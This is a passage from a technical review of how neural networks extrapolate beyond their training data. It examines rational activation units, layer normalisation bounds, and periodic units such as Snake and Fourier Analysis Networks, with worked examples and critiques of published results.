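which is about 0.00032. Two other rules that need only the edge of the data also do well by this calculation:

| Rule outside the training range | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Predict zero | 0.00032 |
| Keep the last value, 0.038 | 0.00059 |
| Continue along the true tangent | 0.0017 |

Predicting zero everywhere gives an error about 350 times smaller than the ReLU network's and about 1,400 times smaller than the KAN's, so outperforming those two networks is a very weak test. The RAN's error is about 2,000 times smaller than that of predicting zero, so the small target values don't explain its low error.

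*Rational ANOVA Networks* attributes the ReLU network's error of 0.11 to its straight tails, which can't follow the function's decay. That explains only a small part of the error, because a straight line with the correct slope would have an error of 0.0017. The true slope at x = 1 is -0.074. To reach an error of 0.11, a line starting from the correct value at each edge would have to rise outward with a slope of about 0.36 or fall through zero with a slope of about 0.41, five or six times the true steepness.

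A ReLU network can learn such a slope and still fit the data. Bending 0.1 before each edge and then following a line that is too steep adds only about 0.00004 to the mean squared error inside the range. The error outside the range then depends on where the last bend falls, which can change from one training run to the next, so the missing information about repeated runs matters.

The KAN's B-splines are zero beyond their grid, so on their own they would give the same score as predicting zero. The KAN's score differs, probably because of its base function, SiLU. For a KAN with a single connection, a base weight of 0.6 would give an error of roughly 0.45 if the splines contributed nothing outside the training range.

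### Why the rational unit can succeed

Runge's function is itself rational, and a RAN unit can match it almost exactly. Set α to 1 and choose

p(x) = c and q(x) = c - 1 + 25cx²,

with a large number c. Softplus(q) exceeds q by less than e^(-q), so the denominator is almost exactly c(1+25x²) and the unit returns 1/(1+25x²). With c = 20, the error is below a billionth at every input, apart from the effect of ε, which a small change to the constant in q removes.

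This construction needs a constant term in q. The main formula in *Rational ANOVA Networks* leaves it out, but the formula in the appendix includes it. Without the constant, the denominator at x = 0 would be fixed at about 1.69, and c could not be large.

Knowing the form of the function makes extrapolation easy. The reciprocal of Runge's function is a parabola, 1+25x², so three exact values determine it. At x = 0, 0.5 and 1, the reciprocals are 1, 7.25 and 26, and the only parabola through these points is 1+25x², so the fit holds however far x is from the data.

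A small measurement error has little effect on this extrapolation, though it would spoil a high-degree polynomial's. If the value at x = 1 is 0.001 too high, the prediction at x = 2.5 rises from 0.0064 to 0.0066.

Demanet and Townsend's limit on extrapolating smooth functions left no reliable digits for Runge's function beyond x = 1.02. The rational unit can extrapolate further because it relies on a stronger assumption than smoothness. It meets both of Rocha and colleagues' conditions, observability and, at least to a very good approximation, representability.

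Training still had to find Runge's function among the functions the unit can represent. The unit's polynomials, of degrees 4 and 3, had several coefficients that Runge's function doesn't need, and these could have caused errors outside the training range. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, four-layer squaring networks failed to extrapolate a quadratic even though suitable weights existed. The RAN's low error is therefore evidence that training can find a nearly correct formula, at least in one test with one input and a target that suits the unit.

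### The Lorentzian test

A second experiment uses the Lorentzian function 1/(1+x²+y²). Physicists use this bell-shaped function, whose tails decay slowly, to describe resonance. The training data was a grid of 200 by 200 points, with x and y between -4 and 4.

| Model | Parameters | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GELU network | about 5,300 | 0.000012 |
| KAN | about 5,200 | 0.00015 |
| RAN | 72 | 0.00000013 |

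The RAN was about 90 times more accurate than the GELU network and more than 1,000 times more accurate than the KAN, with under 2% of their parameters. Its learned coefficients were close to those of the true formula. The reported errors come from the range that the training grid covers, so this tests efficiency rather than extrapolation. The target again suits the network, because a single unit for the pair (x, y) matches it exactly with p = c and q = c - 1 + c(x²+y²).

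Further tests used a sharper version of the function, 1/(1+10(x²+y²)), with different numbers of layers, widths and learning rates. The RAN's test error stayed between 0.00000006 and 0.0000002 in all 18 combinations. More width or depth made little difference because the smallest RAN could already represent the function. For the same reason, these tests are weak evidence of how RANs would do on targets they can't represent.

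### What the unit does far from the data

A positive denominator prevents poles, but it doesn't keep the output bounded. Suppose the highest powers in p and q are xᵐ and xⁿ. Far from the data, there are two cases:

- **q goes to plus infinity:** the denominator grows like xⁿ, so r̃ grows or decays like xᵐ⁻ⁿ.
- **q goes to minus infinity:** softplus(q) vanishes, the denominator approaches 1+ε, and r̃ grows like xᵐ.

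A polynomial of odd degree goes to plus infinity on one side and minus infinity on the other. The test on Runge's function uses degrees 4 and 3, so r̃ approaches a straight line on one side and grows like x⁴ on the other, unless training sets the unwanted leading coefficients exactly to zero.

Small leftover coefficients can go undetected in the test. For example, suppose we add 0.001x⁴ to p and subtract 0.5x³ from q in the almost exact unit with c = 20. The output changes by less than 0.0001 everywhere between -2.5 and 2.5, so this unit would score better than the RAN in the published test. Beyond x = 1,000, however, the cubic term in q outweighs the quadratic one, and the denominator falls to about 1. At x = 2,000, the unit returns 16 billion, while Runge's function is 0.00000001.

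Whether this matters depends on how far outside the training range predictions are needed. The test shows good extrapolation up to 2.5 times the training range, which is useful. It doesn't show the "Perfect Asymptotic Fit" that *Rational ANOVA Networks* describes, because asymptotic behaviour concerns inputs that grow without limit.

The gate can also make the output grow, because any α below 1 leaves the term (1-α)x, which Runge's function doesn't have. With degrees 4 and 3, the quotient can grow linearly and cancel this term, but only if its coefficients have exactly the right values. With degrees 2 and 2, and q going to plus infinity on both sides, the quotient stays bounded and can't cancel it. If nothing cancels the term, α must be within about 0.0002 of 1 to reach the reported error.

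The paper's proof of stability doesn't rule out this growth. It bounds the slope of a unit only for inputs between -B and B, and the bound rises quickly with B. For example, suppose the two polynomials have degrees 4 and 3, and the absolute values of the coefficients in each add up to 1. The bound is then 40 for B = 1, but about 3.6 million for B = 10. The proof helps to show that training won't break down on inputs of a limited size, but it doesn't show that predictions stay reasonable outside the training range.

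### Earlier rational activations

Rational units are older than RANs. Molina, Schramowski and Kersting (2019), in *Padé Activation Units*, replaced the fixed activation function in each layer with

F(x) = (a₀ + a₁x + ... + a₅x⁵) / (1 + |b₁x + ... + b₄x⁴|).

The absolute value keeps the denominator at 1 or above. It also avoids the collapse that can happen with softplus, because the denominator grows in both directions whenever the polynomial inside the absolute value isn't constant. If b₄ isn't zero, the unit grows at most linearly far from the origin. However, it can have a corner where the polynomial crosses zero. Setting a₀ = 1, b₂ = 25 and all other coefficients to zero gives Runge's function exactly.

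In image classification tests, the Padé units usually matched or beat fixed activations. With one shared unit per layer, they added only 50 parameters to a network with 9.2 million. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the results don't show how well the units extrapolate.

In *Rational neural networks*, Boullé, Nakatsukasa and Townsend (2020) chose a cubic divided by a quadratic for their units, partly because this ratio approaches a sloping straight line at both ends, whereas the ratio of two quadratics levels off. Stacking these units triples the degree with each layer while keeping the number of parameters small, so a network with five layers of them can have degree 3⁵ = 243.

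Their theorems compare how many parameters rational and ReLU networks need to approximate each other to a given accuracy on a bounded region. A rational network needs only on the order of log(log(1/ε)) parameters to approximate a ReLU to within ε between -1 and 1. But some rational networks can't be approximated to within ε by a ReLU network unless it has at least on the order of log(1/ε) parameters.

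None of this carries over to inputs outside the region. The proof approximates |x| by x·r(x), where r is a rational function close to -1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. The degree of r's numerator is one higher than that of its denominator, so far from zero r grows linearly and x·r(x) grows quadratically. The approximation to |x| can therefore be extremely accurate between -1 and 1 and still be wrong far outside that range.

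Boullé and colleagues also fitted a solution of the Korteweg-de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water. The mean squared error was 0.00000012 with rational units, 0.0000033 with sines and 0.00019 with ReLUs. This suggests rational units can also be useful on functions that weren't chosen to be simple ratios, but the test was within the range of the data.

*Rational Neural Networks have Expressivity Advantages* (Tang and Townsend, 2026) extends the comparison to GELU and other smooth activations. Part of its argument uses the functions η²/(x²+η²), which include Runge's function at η = 0.2. The curvature at the peak is -2/η², so a smaller η gives a sharper peak. A GELU network with bounded weights needs more parameters as the peak sharpens, while a small rational network can represent it for any η. This result is about fitting the function between -1 and 1, not extrapolating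 beyond that interval.

Tang and Townsend found ordinary rational networks "quite tricky to train" because poles can appear during training, so they used units with an absolute value in the denominator. In a small image classifier, the rational version reached 84.9% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for the best fixed activation. They noticed that the learned units mostly received inputs where their curves were smooth and changed slowly, so the networks made little use of the sharp features that give rational functions their theoretical advantage.

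Rational units can also work badly with normalisation, which already rescales and shifts their inputs. Many combinations of scaling and coefficients then give the same function, which makes training harder. In a second set of tests, adding group normalisation lowered the accuracy of the rational classifiers by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points. These tests, too, used images similar to the training images.

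### Extrapolation with classical rational functions

Numerical analysts have much more experience than neural network researchers in extrapolating with rational functions. Nakatsukasa and Trefethen (2025), in *Applications of AAA rational approximation*, attribute the advantage of rational functions to their poles. Unlike a polynomial, a rational function can have a pole where one is needed, such as at ±0.2i for Runge's function.

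The AAA ("adaptive Antoulas-Anderson") algorithm fits a rational function step by step. At each step, it finds the data point where the current error is largest, makes the next function pass through that point, and adjusts the rest of the fit to keep the errors at the other points small. It stops when the error at the data points is below a chosen limit.

AAA avoids writing the function as p(x)/q(x). In a good approximation, both polynomials may have to vary enormously in size, so rounding errors destroy the result. Instead, it uses

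r(x) = [Σ fₖβₖ/(x-tₖ)] / [Σ βₖ/(x-tₖ)],

where the tₖ are selected data points, the fₖ are their values and the βₖ are weights. This is still a ratio of polynomials, but computers can evaluate it much more accurately. RAN units use the less stable form. At degrees as low as 4 and 3 this may do little harm, but it could become a problem at high degrees.

Nakatsukasa and Trefethen warn that AAA is least reliable for real functions on real intervals, where unwanted poles can appear between the samples. The approximation then fits every data point but becomes infinite somewhere between them. The Padé and RAN units have the advantage of forcing the denominator to stay positive, which prevents such poles.

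A good fit to the data doesn't guarantee good extrapolation here either. AAA can always fit a finite set of exact values, because in the worst case it passes through all of them. To be informative beyond the data, the fitted function also has to be close to the best rational function of its degree, and Nakatsukasa and Trefethen call proving this the main theoretical challenge. *The AAA algorithm for rational approximation* (2016) calls rational approximation the most powerful general technique for analytic continuation, but notes that the underlying problem is ill-posed, meaning extremely sensitive to errors.

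### When the law is a ratio

The best argument for rational units is that many laws of science are ratios. One example is the Michaelis-Menten law for the speed v of a reaction that an enzyme speeds up:

v = V·s/(K+s),

where s is the concentration of the starting substance, V is the maximum speed and K is the concentration at which the reaction runs at half that speed. For large s, the speed levels off at V. Unlike a ReLU network, a rational unit has the right kind of tail for this, and the data also help determine the height of the plateau.

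*Rational ANOVA Networks* reports a typical error of 0.000000085 on this law. It reports the same error on the special relativity formula for combining two velocities, (u+v)/(1+uv/c²), where an ordinary network has an error of 0.0006 and a KAN 0.0012. A rational unit is a sensible choice if a scientist has good reason to expect a ratio.

The RAN's performance on other laws is less certain. The same benchmark of 14 physics formulas includes five with exponentials, sines, cosines or logarithms. The RAN's errors on these were small, between 0.000012 and 0.000085, and it did better than the KAN on four and worse on the logarithm. But *Rational ANOVA Networks* describes no separate test range for these formulas, and it reports no test outside the training range on a target that clearly isn't a ratio.

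Its own example of how a ratio can approximate an exponential shows what could happen there. The approximation is

eˣ ≈ (1+x/2)/(1-x/2).

Replacing x with -x gives a formula for exponential decay. At x = 0.5 it gives 0.60, close to the true value of 0.61. At x = 10 it gives -0.67, while the true value is 0.00005, and the formula approaches -1 as x increases further.

A different ratio, 1/(1+x+x²/2), also fits well near zero and decays to zero. At x = 10 it gives 0.016, which is about 360 times too large but may be close enough if only the absolute error matters. The choice between these two ratios determines the tail, and someone who doesn't know the law has to guess. No fixed ratio of polynomials can match a sine wave indefinitely, because a nonconstant ratio can't keep repeating.

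Some of the paper's discovery results also need checking. It classifies eight of the 14 formulas as exact recoveries, but two of them contain square roots, which no ratio of polynomials can equal. It also reports recovering the van der Waals gas law,

P = RT/(V-b) - a/V²,

where P, V and T are the pressure, volume and temperature of the gas. This law has a pole at V = b. A unit with a positive denominator can't have that pole, so it can match the law only at a distance from it.

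In another test, the target was a resonance peak. The formula printed for the RAN, 1/(E⁴-4.82E²+6.05), peaks at E = 1.55 with a height of 4.1, while the KAN's formula peaks near E = 2.4 with a height of about 1. The paper gives both a high R² on the same target, 0.998 and 0.945. Curves this different can't both fit the target that closely, so at least one formula or score must be wrong, unless the two formulas use different units.

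### Division units with a wider choice of functions

An earlier approach added division to a network that could also use other functions. *Extrapolation and learning equations* (2016) had introduced that network, EQL, without division. It was made of sines, cosines, products and units that pass on their input, and was trained to find short formulas. On the motion of a cart with a pendulum, whose equations contain a division, its error rose from 0.01 inside the training range to between 0.06 and 0.18 outside it.

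Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018), in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, added division to the last layer. Each division unit returns a/b when b is above a small threshold and zero otherwise, and the training loss penalises denominators below the threshold. The threshold starts high and shrinks during training, so that the network can eventually learn the exact ratio.

Their method also constrains the network outside its training range. Every 50 passes through the training examples, it picks random inputs from the wider range where the network will make predictions. It then penalises small or negative denominators and outputs beyond a chosen limit, such as ±10 when the expected outputs lie between -3 and 3, which doesn't require the correct outputs for those inputs. RANs have no such check on the size of their predictions outside the training range.

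One of the test formulas was sin(πx₁)/(x₂²+1), which isn't a ratio of polynomials. The training data were 10,000 noisy points with both inputs between -1 and 1, and the test points lay outside that square, with inputs up to ±2. Sahoo and colleagues repeated training ten times from different starting weights, because the method can settle on a wrong formula. They report that in many cases the method can find the true equation and extrapolate, for systems that have an exact formula.

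A few measurements from outside the training range made it easier to choose the correct network, and about 40 were enough to pick it from more than 100 candidates. Without them, Sahoo and colleagues chose the network that best balanced a small error inside the range against a small number of active units. That rule assumes that the true law is short when written with the available functions, as Runge's function is when written with a rational unit.

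## Layer normalisation and bounded predictions

Layer normalisation, a standard part of language models, can keep a network's output bounded, which the positive denominator of a rational unit cannot. Ziomek and colleagues proved that one normalisation layer anywhere in a very wide, fully connected network keeps its average prediction within fixed limits, for every training set and at any distance from the data. This is probably the most general guarantee for a single choice of architecture.

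### How normalisation removes size

Layer normalisation takes the values that a layer computes for one input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Networks usually then multiply each result by a learned scale and add a learned shift.

Take a layer with one input x and three units that compute x + 1, 2x and 6x - 1:

| x | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
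| 1 | 2, 2, 5 | -0.71, -0.71, 1.41 |
| 10 | 11, 20, 59 | -0.91, -0.48, 1.39 |
| 100 | 101, 200, 599 | -0.92, -0.46, 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 1,001, 2,000, 5,999 | -0.93, -0.46, 1.39 |

Multiplying a large x by ten makes the values entering layer normalisation about ten times larger but barely changes the normalised values. As x becomes large and negative, the normalised values approach those for large positive x with opposite signs, so the network's output can level off at a different value in each direction.

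In practice, software adds a tiny number ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Yazdanpanah (2026), in *Revisiting Layer Normalization*, gives the exact effect of multiplying all the values by a positive number a. If their variance is v, the normalised values change by a factor of

a·√(v+ε) / √(a²v+ε).

With v = 1 and ε = 0.00001, this factor never exceeds 1.000005, however large a is.

*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes the same property geometrically, noting that the output of layer normalisation always lies on an ellipsoid. Later layers therefore receive inputs from a bounded region and can produce only bounded outputs.

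We can calculate a limit on a trained network's output from its weights. The normalised values of 128 units form a vector of length at most √128, or about 11.3, before any learned scaling. Suppose ReLUs and two weight matrices follow, and the matrices stretch vectors by factors of at most 3 and 2. The output can't exceed 68, plus whatever the biases add. This limit doesn't hold if the signal can bypass the normalisation, for example through a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output.

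### Why the average prediction stays bounded

A limit calculated from the weights is different for every trained network. Ziomek and colleagues instead derive one from the training data, using the neural tangent kernel Θ. In the limit of infinite width, the average prediction over random starting weights is

E[f(x)] = Σ cᵢ·Θ(x, xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the training inputs and the coefficients cᵢ don't depend on x. The average prediction can therefore grow without limit only if the kernel values do.

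Without normalisation, a single training example can be enough to make predictions grow without bound. If the label at x₁ is 4, the average prediction is 4·Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁), which for a ReLU network grows in proportion to the distance as x moves outward in the direction of x₁. The general proof uses training inputs that all lie at angles of less than 90° to each other. Ziomek and colleagues note that this is very unlikely with many input variables, because most pairs of inputs are then nearly perpendicular.

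The kernel Θ measures how strongly small changes in the weights shift the predictions. With one normalisation layer, Θ(x, x) never exceeds some constant C. Changing a first-layer weight by 0.01 changes its unit's value by 0.01x, but normalisation then divides this change by a standard deviation that also grows with x. A general property of kernels implies that Θ(x, xᵢ) can't exceed C either, so the average prediction is bounded for every training set.

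The result covers ReLU, GELU and most other common activation functions. It also applies to networks with convolutions or attention if they start with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation.

### How large the bound is

Let n be the number of training examples and M the largest absolute value among their labels. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. It is close to zero when the kernel barely distinguishes some of those inputs. The average prediction then satisfies

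|E[f(x)]| ≤ n·C·M/λ.

Ziomek and colleagues give the bound as n·√(C·M/λ), which can't be right. Doubling every label doubles the average prediction but increases their bound by only 41%. For one training example with label 4 and λ = C, their formula gives a limit of 2, but the trained network predicts 4 there. The proof wrongly takes the square roots of several quantities, and correcting those steps gives the formula above. The prediction is still bounded, so their main conclusion stands.

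The corrected bound can be extremely loose. Since λ is never larger than C, the bound is at least n times the largest label. In the protein experiment, with 40,132 training examples, the bound would be more than 40,000 times the largest label.

The bound is even looser when training inputs are similar. Suppose two inputs each have a kernel value of C with themselves and 0.999C with each other. Then λ is 0.001C, and the bound is 2,000·M. But if both labels are 1, the average prediction is at most 1.001 at every input. The bound is so large partly because it also covers conflicting labels, such as 1 and -1, which require large coefficients of opposite signs. Even for those labels, a standard argument about kernels gives a smaller limit of M·√(nC/λ), or about 45.

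Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may not be tight in the average case, but they call it "a certificate of safety for critical tasks". An engineer would need a much smaller bound to certify a machine.

### Individual networks

The theorem bounds the average prediction of infinitely wide networks trained to convergence from different starting weights. Two networks that predict 1,000 and -1,000 average zero, so a bound on the average doesn't ensure that either prediction is reasonable. The bound calculated from a network's weights applies to that individual network, but it may be very large.

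Ziomek and colleagues also prove that no single limit covers all the normalised networks that minimise the training loss. A small example shows why. Let four units compute K, x, -x and -K, where K is a large constant. Normalising these values and multiplying the second one by K/√2 gives

x / √(1 + x²/K²).

With K = 1,000, this matches the line y = x to within a millionth between -1 and 1. It stays close to the line for hundreds of units and levels off only at 1,000. With K = 1,000,000, it levels off at a million. Each of these networks is bounded, but the training data can't rule out those with enormous limits. The theorem's bound therefore depends on which of the networks that fit the data gradient descent finds, as does the theorem that ReLU networks continue in straight lines.

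### Toy functions, proteins and faces

Ziomek and colleagues tested ordinary ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, using five random seeds for each. Outside the training range, the networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while the normalised networks quickly levelled off. It made little difference whether normalisation came before the first hidden layer, the last one or both.

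Predictions that level off have bounded errors on the sine wave, but larger errors on the straight line and the parabola than predictions that continue the trend.

The protein experiment used 45,730 examples, each with nine physical and chemical measurements. The networks predicted a measure of how far the atoms in one version of a protein's structure lie from those in another. They trained on 90% of the proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms, and the outside test used all of the roughly 1,100 larger ones. The table gives average R² values over ten runs. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average of the test set.

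| Model | Smaller proteins | Larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before both hidden layers | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Before the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Before the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Normalisation made little difference for the smaller proteins but clearly helped with the larger ones. The networks without it made more extreme predictions, and their errors grew fastest with surface area. Ziomek and colleagues conclude that the normalised networks had smaller errors because their predictions were less extreme.

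XGBoost's predictions are bounded too, because it adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each of which can return only a finite set of values. Yet it did worst on the larger proteins. Boundedness alone therefore can't explain the advantage of the normalised networks. They must also have levelled off at more suitable values or continued the trend far enough beyond the training range to help.

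In the other practical test, networks estimated age from photographs in UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 faces of people aged 0 to 116. Ziomek and colleagues trained on four of the collection's five ethnic categories (White, Black, Asian and Indian) and used the fifth, Others, as the outside test. A fixed, already trained image network turned each photograph into features, and two trainable hidden layers estimated the age from them.

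Over 250 runs, networks with normalisation at the first hidden layer had an average R² of 0.68 on familiar categories and 0.47 on Others. With normalisation at both layers, the averages were 0.66 and 0.42. Networks with normalisation at only the second layer did worse on Others, but still clearly better than those with none.

The theorem doesn't explain this result well, because it bounds predictions for inputs that grow very large. A face from another category has pixel values in the usual range, and the features the network computes from it are probably of normal size too. On such inputs, a network can drift towards its best constant prediction with or without normalisation, as Kang and colleagues found. The fall in R² is also hard to interpret, because R² depends on how widely ages vary within each test group.

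### When a bounded wrong answer is better

Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose network sets motor voltages from camera images. If the scene is brighter than any training image, an unbounded network could output an extreme voltage and cause an accident. A wrong but moderate voltage is usually less dangerous, especially if the scene soon returns to normal and the controller can correct the movement.

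A simpler protection is to cap the output at the highest voltage the motor tolerates. The engineer then knows the limit in advance, and the system can raise an alarm whenever the network's uncapped output exceeds it. Layer normalisation provides neither benefit, although it may make predictions below the limit more accurate, as it did for the larger proteins.

Bounded errors are worse when people rely on implausible values to notice failures. An estimated age of 240 is obviously wrong, but an estimate of 35 for a person of 60 may go unquestioned. The weather networks trained without strong storms had this problem, forecasting believable storms that were far too weak.

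Bounded predictions are worse than unbounded ones when a decision depends on crossing a threshold. Suppose a model learns to predict a river's level from rainfall of up to 100 mm, which raises the river to 5 m, and the town evacuates at 7 m. A model that levels off at 5.5 m will never trigger an evacuation, however much rain falls. One that keeps rising by 0.05 m per millimetre of rain reaches 7 m at 140 mm. Its forecast for 200 mm may be far too high, but it will still trigger the evacuation.

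One way to reduce this risk is to monitor the standard deviation that normalisation divides by. Normalisation removes the information that an input was unusually large before it reaches later layers, but the standard deviation still reflects it. In the example with three units, the standard deviation is 21 at x = 10 and 215 at x = 100. A system could record its range during training and warn the user when a new input produces a value far outside that range. This would catch very large inputs, but not unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size.

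### Networks without layer normalisation

Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced normalisation with Dynamic Tanh. *SCALAR* (2025) gives its formula as

γ·tanh(αx) + β,

where training adjusts α, β and γ. The idea came from the observation that layer normalisation in trained transformers often turns inputs into outputs along an S-shaped curve. Ziomek and colleagues suspect that Dynamic Tanh works for this reason, since normalisation in an infinitely wide layer has a similar shape.

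Dynamic Tanh also bounds the values passed to later layers, but it treats each value separately. With α = 0.5, γ = 1 and β = 0, it turns 10, 20 and 60 into three numbers within 0.0001 of 1. Layer normalisation turns the same inputs into -0.93, -0.46 and 1.39, which preserves their relative distances. Ziomek and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover Dynamic Tanh.

*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) found that another S-shaped function, erf(αx + s), did better than both layer normalisation and Dynamic Tanh on tasks involving images, speech and DNA. The paper attributes the gain mainly to better generalisation rather than a closer fit to the training data. Such benchmarks usually test generalisation on new examples from the same sources as the training data, so the result is little evidence about inputs far outside the training range.

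Other methods remove normalisation without replacing it with an S-shaped function. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removes it from the language model GPT-2 XL after training. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) gradually replaces the internal normalisation layers with fixed rescaling during training, but keeps the final one by default. With fixed rescaling, the internal layers no longer limit the size of a signal, but the final normalisation still bounds the values that reach the output layer.

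Losing the bound may matter less in a language model than in a controller, because a language model's inputs are words or word pieces from a fixed list and can't become arbitrarily large. But the text can become longer. *Layer Normalization Improves Length Generalization* (Li, Boduljak and Zhou) found that the outputs of attention, the step that combines information from different positions, vary less as the text gets longer. Normalisation can compensate because it enlarges weak signals as well as shrinking strong ones.

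Normalisation can also make predictions correct outside the training distribution if the task involves rescaling. The power method, for example, finds the direction in which data vary most by repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix and rescaling the result to length 1. If the matrix doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, ten multiplications turn (1, 1) into (1024, 1). Rescaled, this is approximately (1, 0.001), close to the correct direction, (1, 0).

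*Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) studies small transformers that apply the same trained layer repeatedly. It proves that models trained with and without normalisation perform differently, and that the learned step also works on data from new distributions. The data columns must all have length 1, so this result covers new directions and combinations, not larger inputs.

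## Units matched to the task: sine, multiplication and shortest paths

Layer normalisation helped with the power method because that method involves rescaling. For the same reason, researchers have built many other operations into networks, including sine, multiplication and taking the smallest of several numbers. With the right weights, such a network can be correct however far an input is from the training data. Training finds those weights much more reliably for some operations than for others.

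### Snake

An obvious way to predict a wave is to use sines as activation functions, but sine units are hard to train. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, blame the fact that a sine both rises and falls. Shifting a unit's input by 2π leaves its output unchanged, which creates infinitely many local minima. A local minimum is a setting of the weights where every small change raises the loss, even if a much better setting exists elsewhere. They proposed an activation function called Snake,

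Snake(u) = u + sin²(au)/a,

where a sets the frequency of the ripples. Its slope is 1 + sin(2au), which is never negative, so Snake never falls.

Two Snake units are enough to represent a sine wave exactly. If they receive u and -u, the straight parts cancel:

Snake(u) + Snake(-u) = 2sin²(au)/a = (1 - cos(2au))/a.

With u = (x + π/2)/(2a), this equals (1 + sin x)/a. Multiplying by a and subtracting 1 gives sin x for every x.

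Ziyin and colleagues use the same idea to prove what they call a universal extrapolation theorem. For any continuous periodic function with a piecewise continuous slope, some Snake network with one hidden layer stays within a chosen tolerance of the function on the whole number line. This is stronger than the usual approximation theorems, which cover only a bounded region. But it shows only that such a network exists, and it also holds for plain sine units, which they consider hard to train.

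In the main experiment, networks were trained to fit sin x, with a = 10 for Snake. The Snake network continued the wave with the right frequency and a slightly wrong height, while ReLU and tanh networks did not continue it at all. On the sum of a slow wave and a smaller, faster one, a Snake network with a = 1 smoothed over the fast wave as if it were noise, while one with a = 16 seemed to learn it. A large a may help because the network starts with a wider range of frequencies. With a = 10, input weights between -1 and 1 correspond to frequencies from 0 to 20, so some units in a wide network start close to the right frequency.

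Snake also did well on some real data. With its parameter a trainable, it continued the yearly temperature cycle on a Pacific island with the correct period. On 25 measurements of one person's body temperature over ten days, it predicted a daily low at about 4 am, although there were no measurements between midnight and 8 am. The body temperature data had no test set, so the support for that prediction is general medical knowledge.

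A periodic unit will continue a cycle whether or not the cycle is real. In a forecast of the US stock market, Snake had the lowest error of the methods tested for February to May 2020. It also forecast a slump lasting until about early 2022, but US share prices reached new records by August 2020.

### Why gradient descent misses the frequency

Suppose the data are the values of sin x between -5π and 5π, which is five full waves. The model is sin(ωx), and the frequency ω is the only number to learn. The mean squared error is

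1 - s(5π(ω-1)) + s(5π(ω+1)) - ½·s(10πω), where s(u) = sin(u)/u.

| ω | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 1.3 | 1.18 |
| 1.4 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.90 |
| 1.6 | 1.00 |
| 1.7 | 1.07 |

Gradient descent only moves downhill, so it finds the correct frequency only from starting values of ω between about 0.7 and 1.3. From ω = 1.2 it reaches the correct frequency, but from ω = 1.4 it moves away and stops near 1.5.

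A longer record determines the frequency more precisely but makes it harder to find. With fifty waves instead of five, the valley around the correct frequency is ten times narrower, spanning only about 0.97 to 1.03. A very short record is easier to fit but determines the frequency less precisely. *Neural Mode Decomposition based on Fourier neural network and frequency clustering* (2021) reports that a network of this general kind, trained on a single period, learned a wrong frequency.

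Real networks can also change the height of each wave, which can make the right frequency harder to learn. At a wrong frequency, the error in the example is about 1, but reducing the wave's height to zero lowers it to 0.5. The gradient for ω is proportional to the height, so the frequency stops changing as the wave shrinks.

Snake's steady rise doesn't remove these hills and valleys. If one Snake unit is trained to match another with a different a, the straight parts cancel in the error and leave two waves of different frequencies, much as in the example. In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) trained a single Snake unit to match another with a = 1, starting from values of a between 0.7 and 1.3. Most runs settled in a nearby local minimum, and only a small minority found a = 1.

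They also trained networks with 128 Snake units, whose frequencies a started between 1 and 6. Training often raised these frequencies. The ripples in Snake are at most 1/a high, so at a = 100 the unit is within 0.01 of a straight line. The networks then fit the training points with these almost straight units instead of reaching the solution that corresponds to the wave.

Belcak and Wattenhofer then compared many architectures on a collection of periodic signals with values between -1 and 1. The training data covered five periods on each side of zero, and the test covered the next five on each side. These are some of the mean squared errors on signals without noise:

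| Model | Error outside the data |
|---|---|
| Sine units | 0.209 |
| Snake, fixed frequency | 0.375 |
| Snake, trainable frequency | 0.391 |
| x + sin x units | 5.095 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 0.071 |
| Best population method | 0.046 |

Snake did worse than the plain sine it was meant to improve on. The recurrent network predicts each value from the previous seven, then uses its own predictions as inputs, so it doesn't need an explicit frequency. By contrast, in Ziyin and colleagues' test on one noisy sine wave, Snake clearly beat a simpler recurrent network. The larger collection is better evidence about periodic signals in general, although some of its other results look unreliable. In the tests with noise and with an added trend, the rows for sine and cosine units are identical to the last digit, which is probably a copying error.

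The population method deals with local minima by trying several starting points. Each small network has its own guess p for the period and takes the remainder of x divided by p as its input. The method starts with eight guesses, then spends ten generations keeping the best networks and placing new guesses between neighbouring ones. The initial guesses lay between 0.5 and 1, the same range as the true periods, which made the search somewhat easier. The method took only 12 to 15% longer than training a Snake network with fixed frequencies.

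### Fourier Analysis Networks

Fourier Analysis Networks, or FANs, mix waves with ordinary units. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), who introduced them in *FAN*, compute each hidden layer as

[cos(Wx), sin(Wx), σ(Vx + b)].

By default, a quarter of the layer's outputs are cosines, a quarter are sines and half come from a standard activation function σ. Dong and colleagues argue that in a plain stack of sine and cosine layers, the earlier layers mainly adjust frequencies and only the last one sets the heights of the waves. They keep ordinary units in every layer to avoid this.

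The plots in the FAN paper show FANs following several periodic functions closely both inside and outside the training range, while an MLP, a KAN and a transformer fail. The paper also reports that Snake had only a limited effect outside the range. But a FAN still learns its frequencies by gradient descent, so it can still get stuck in local minima. It also contains ordinary units, and unless their contributions cancel or vanish outside the training range, they add a straight line or a constant shift to the wave.

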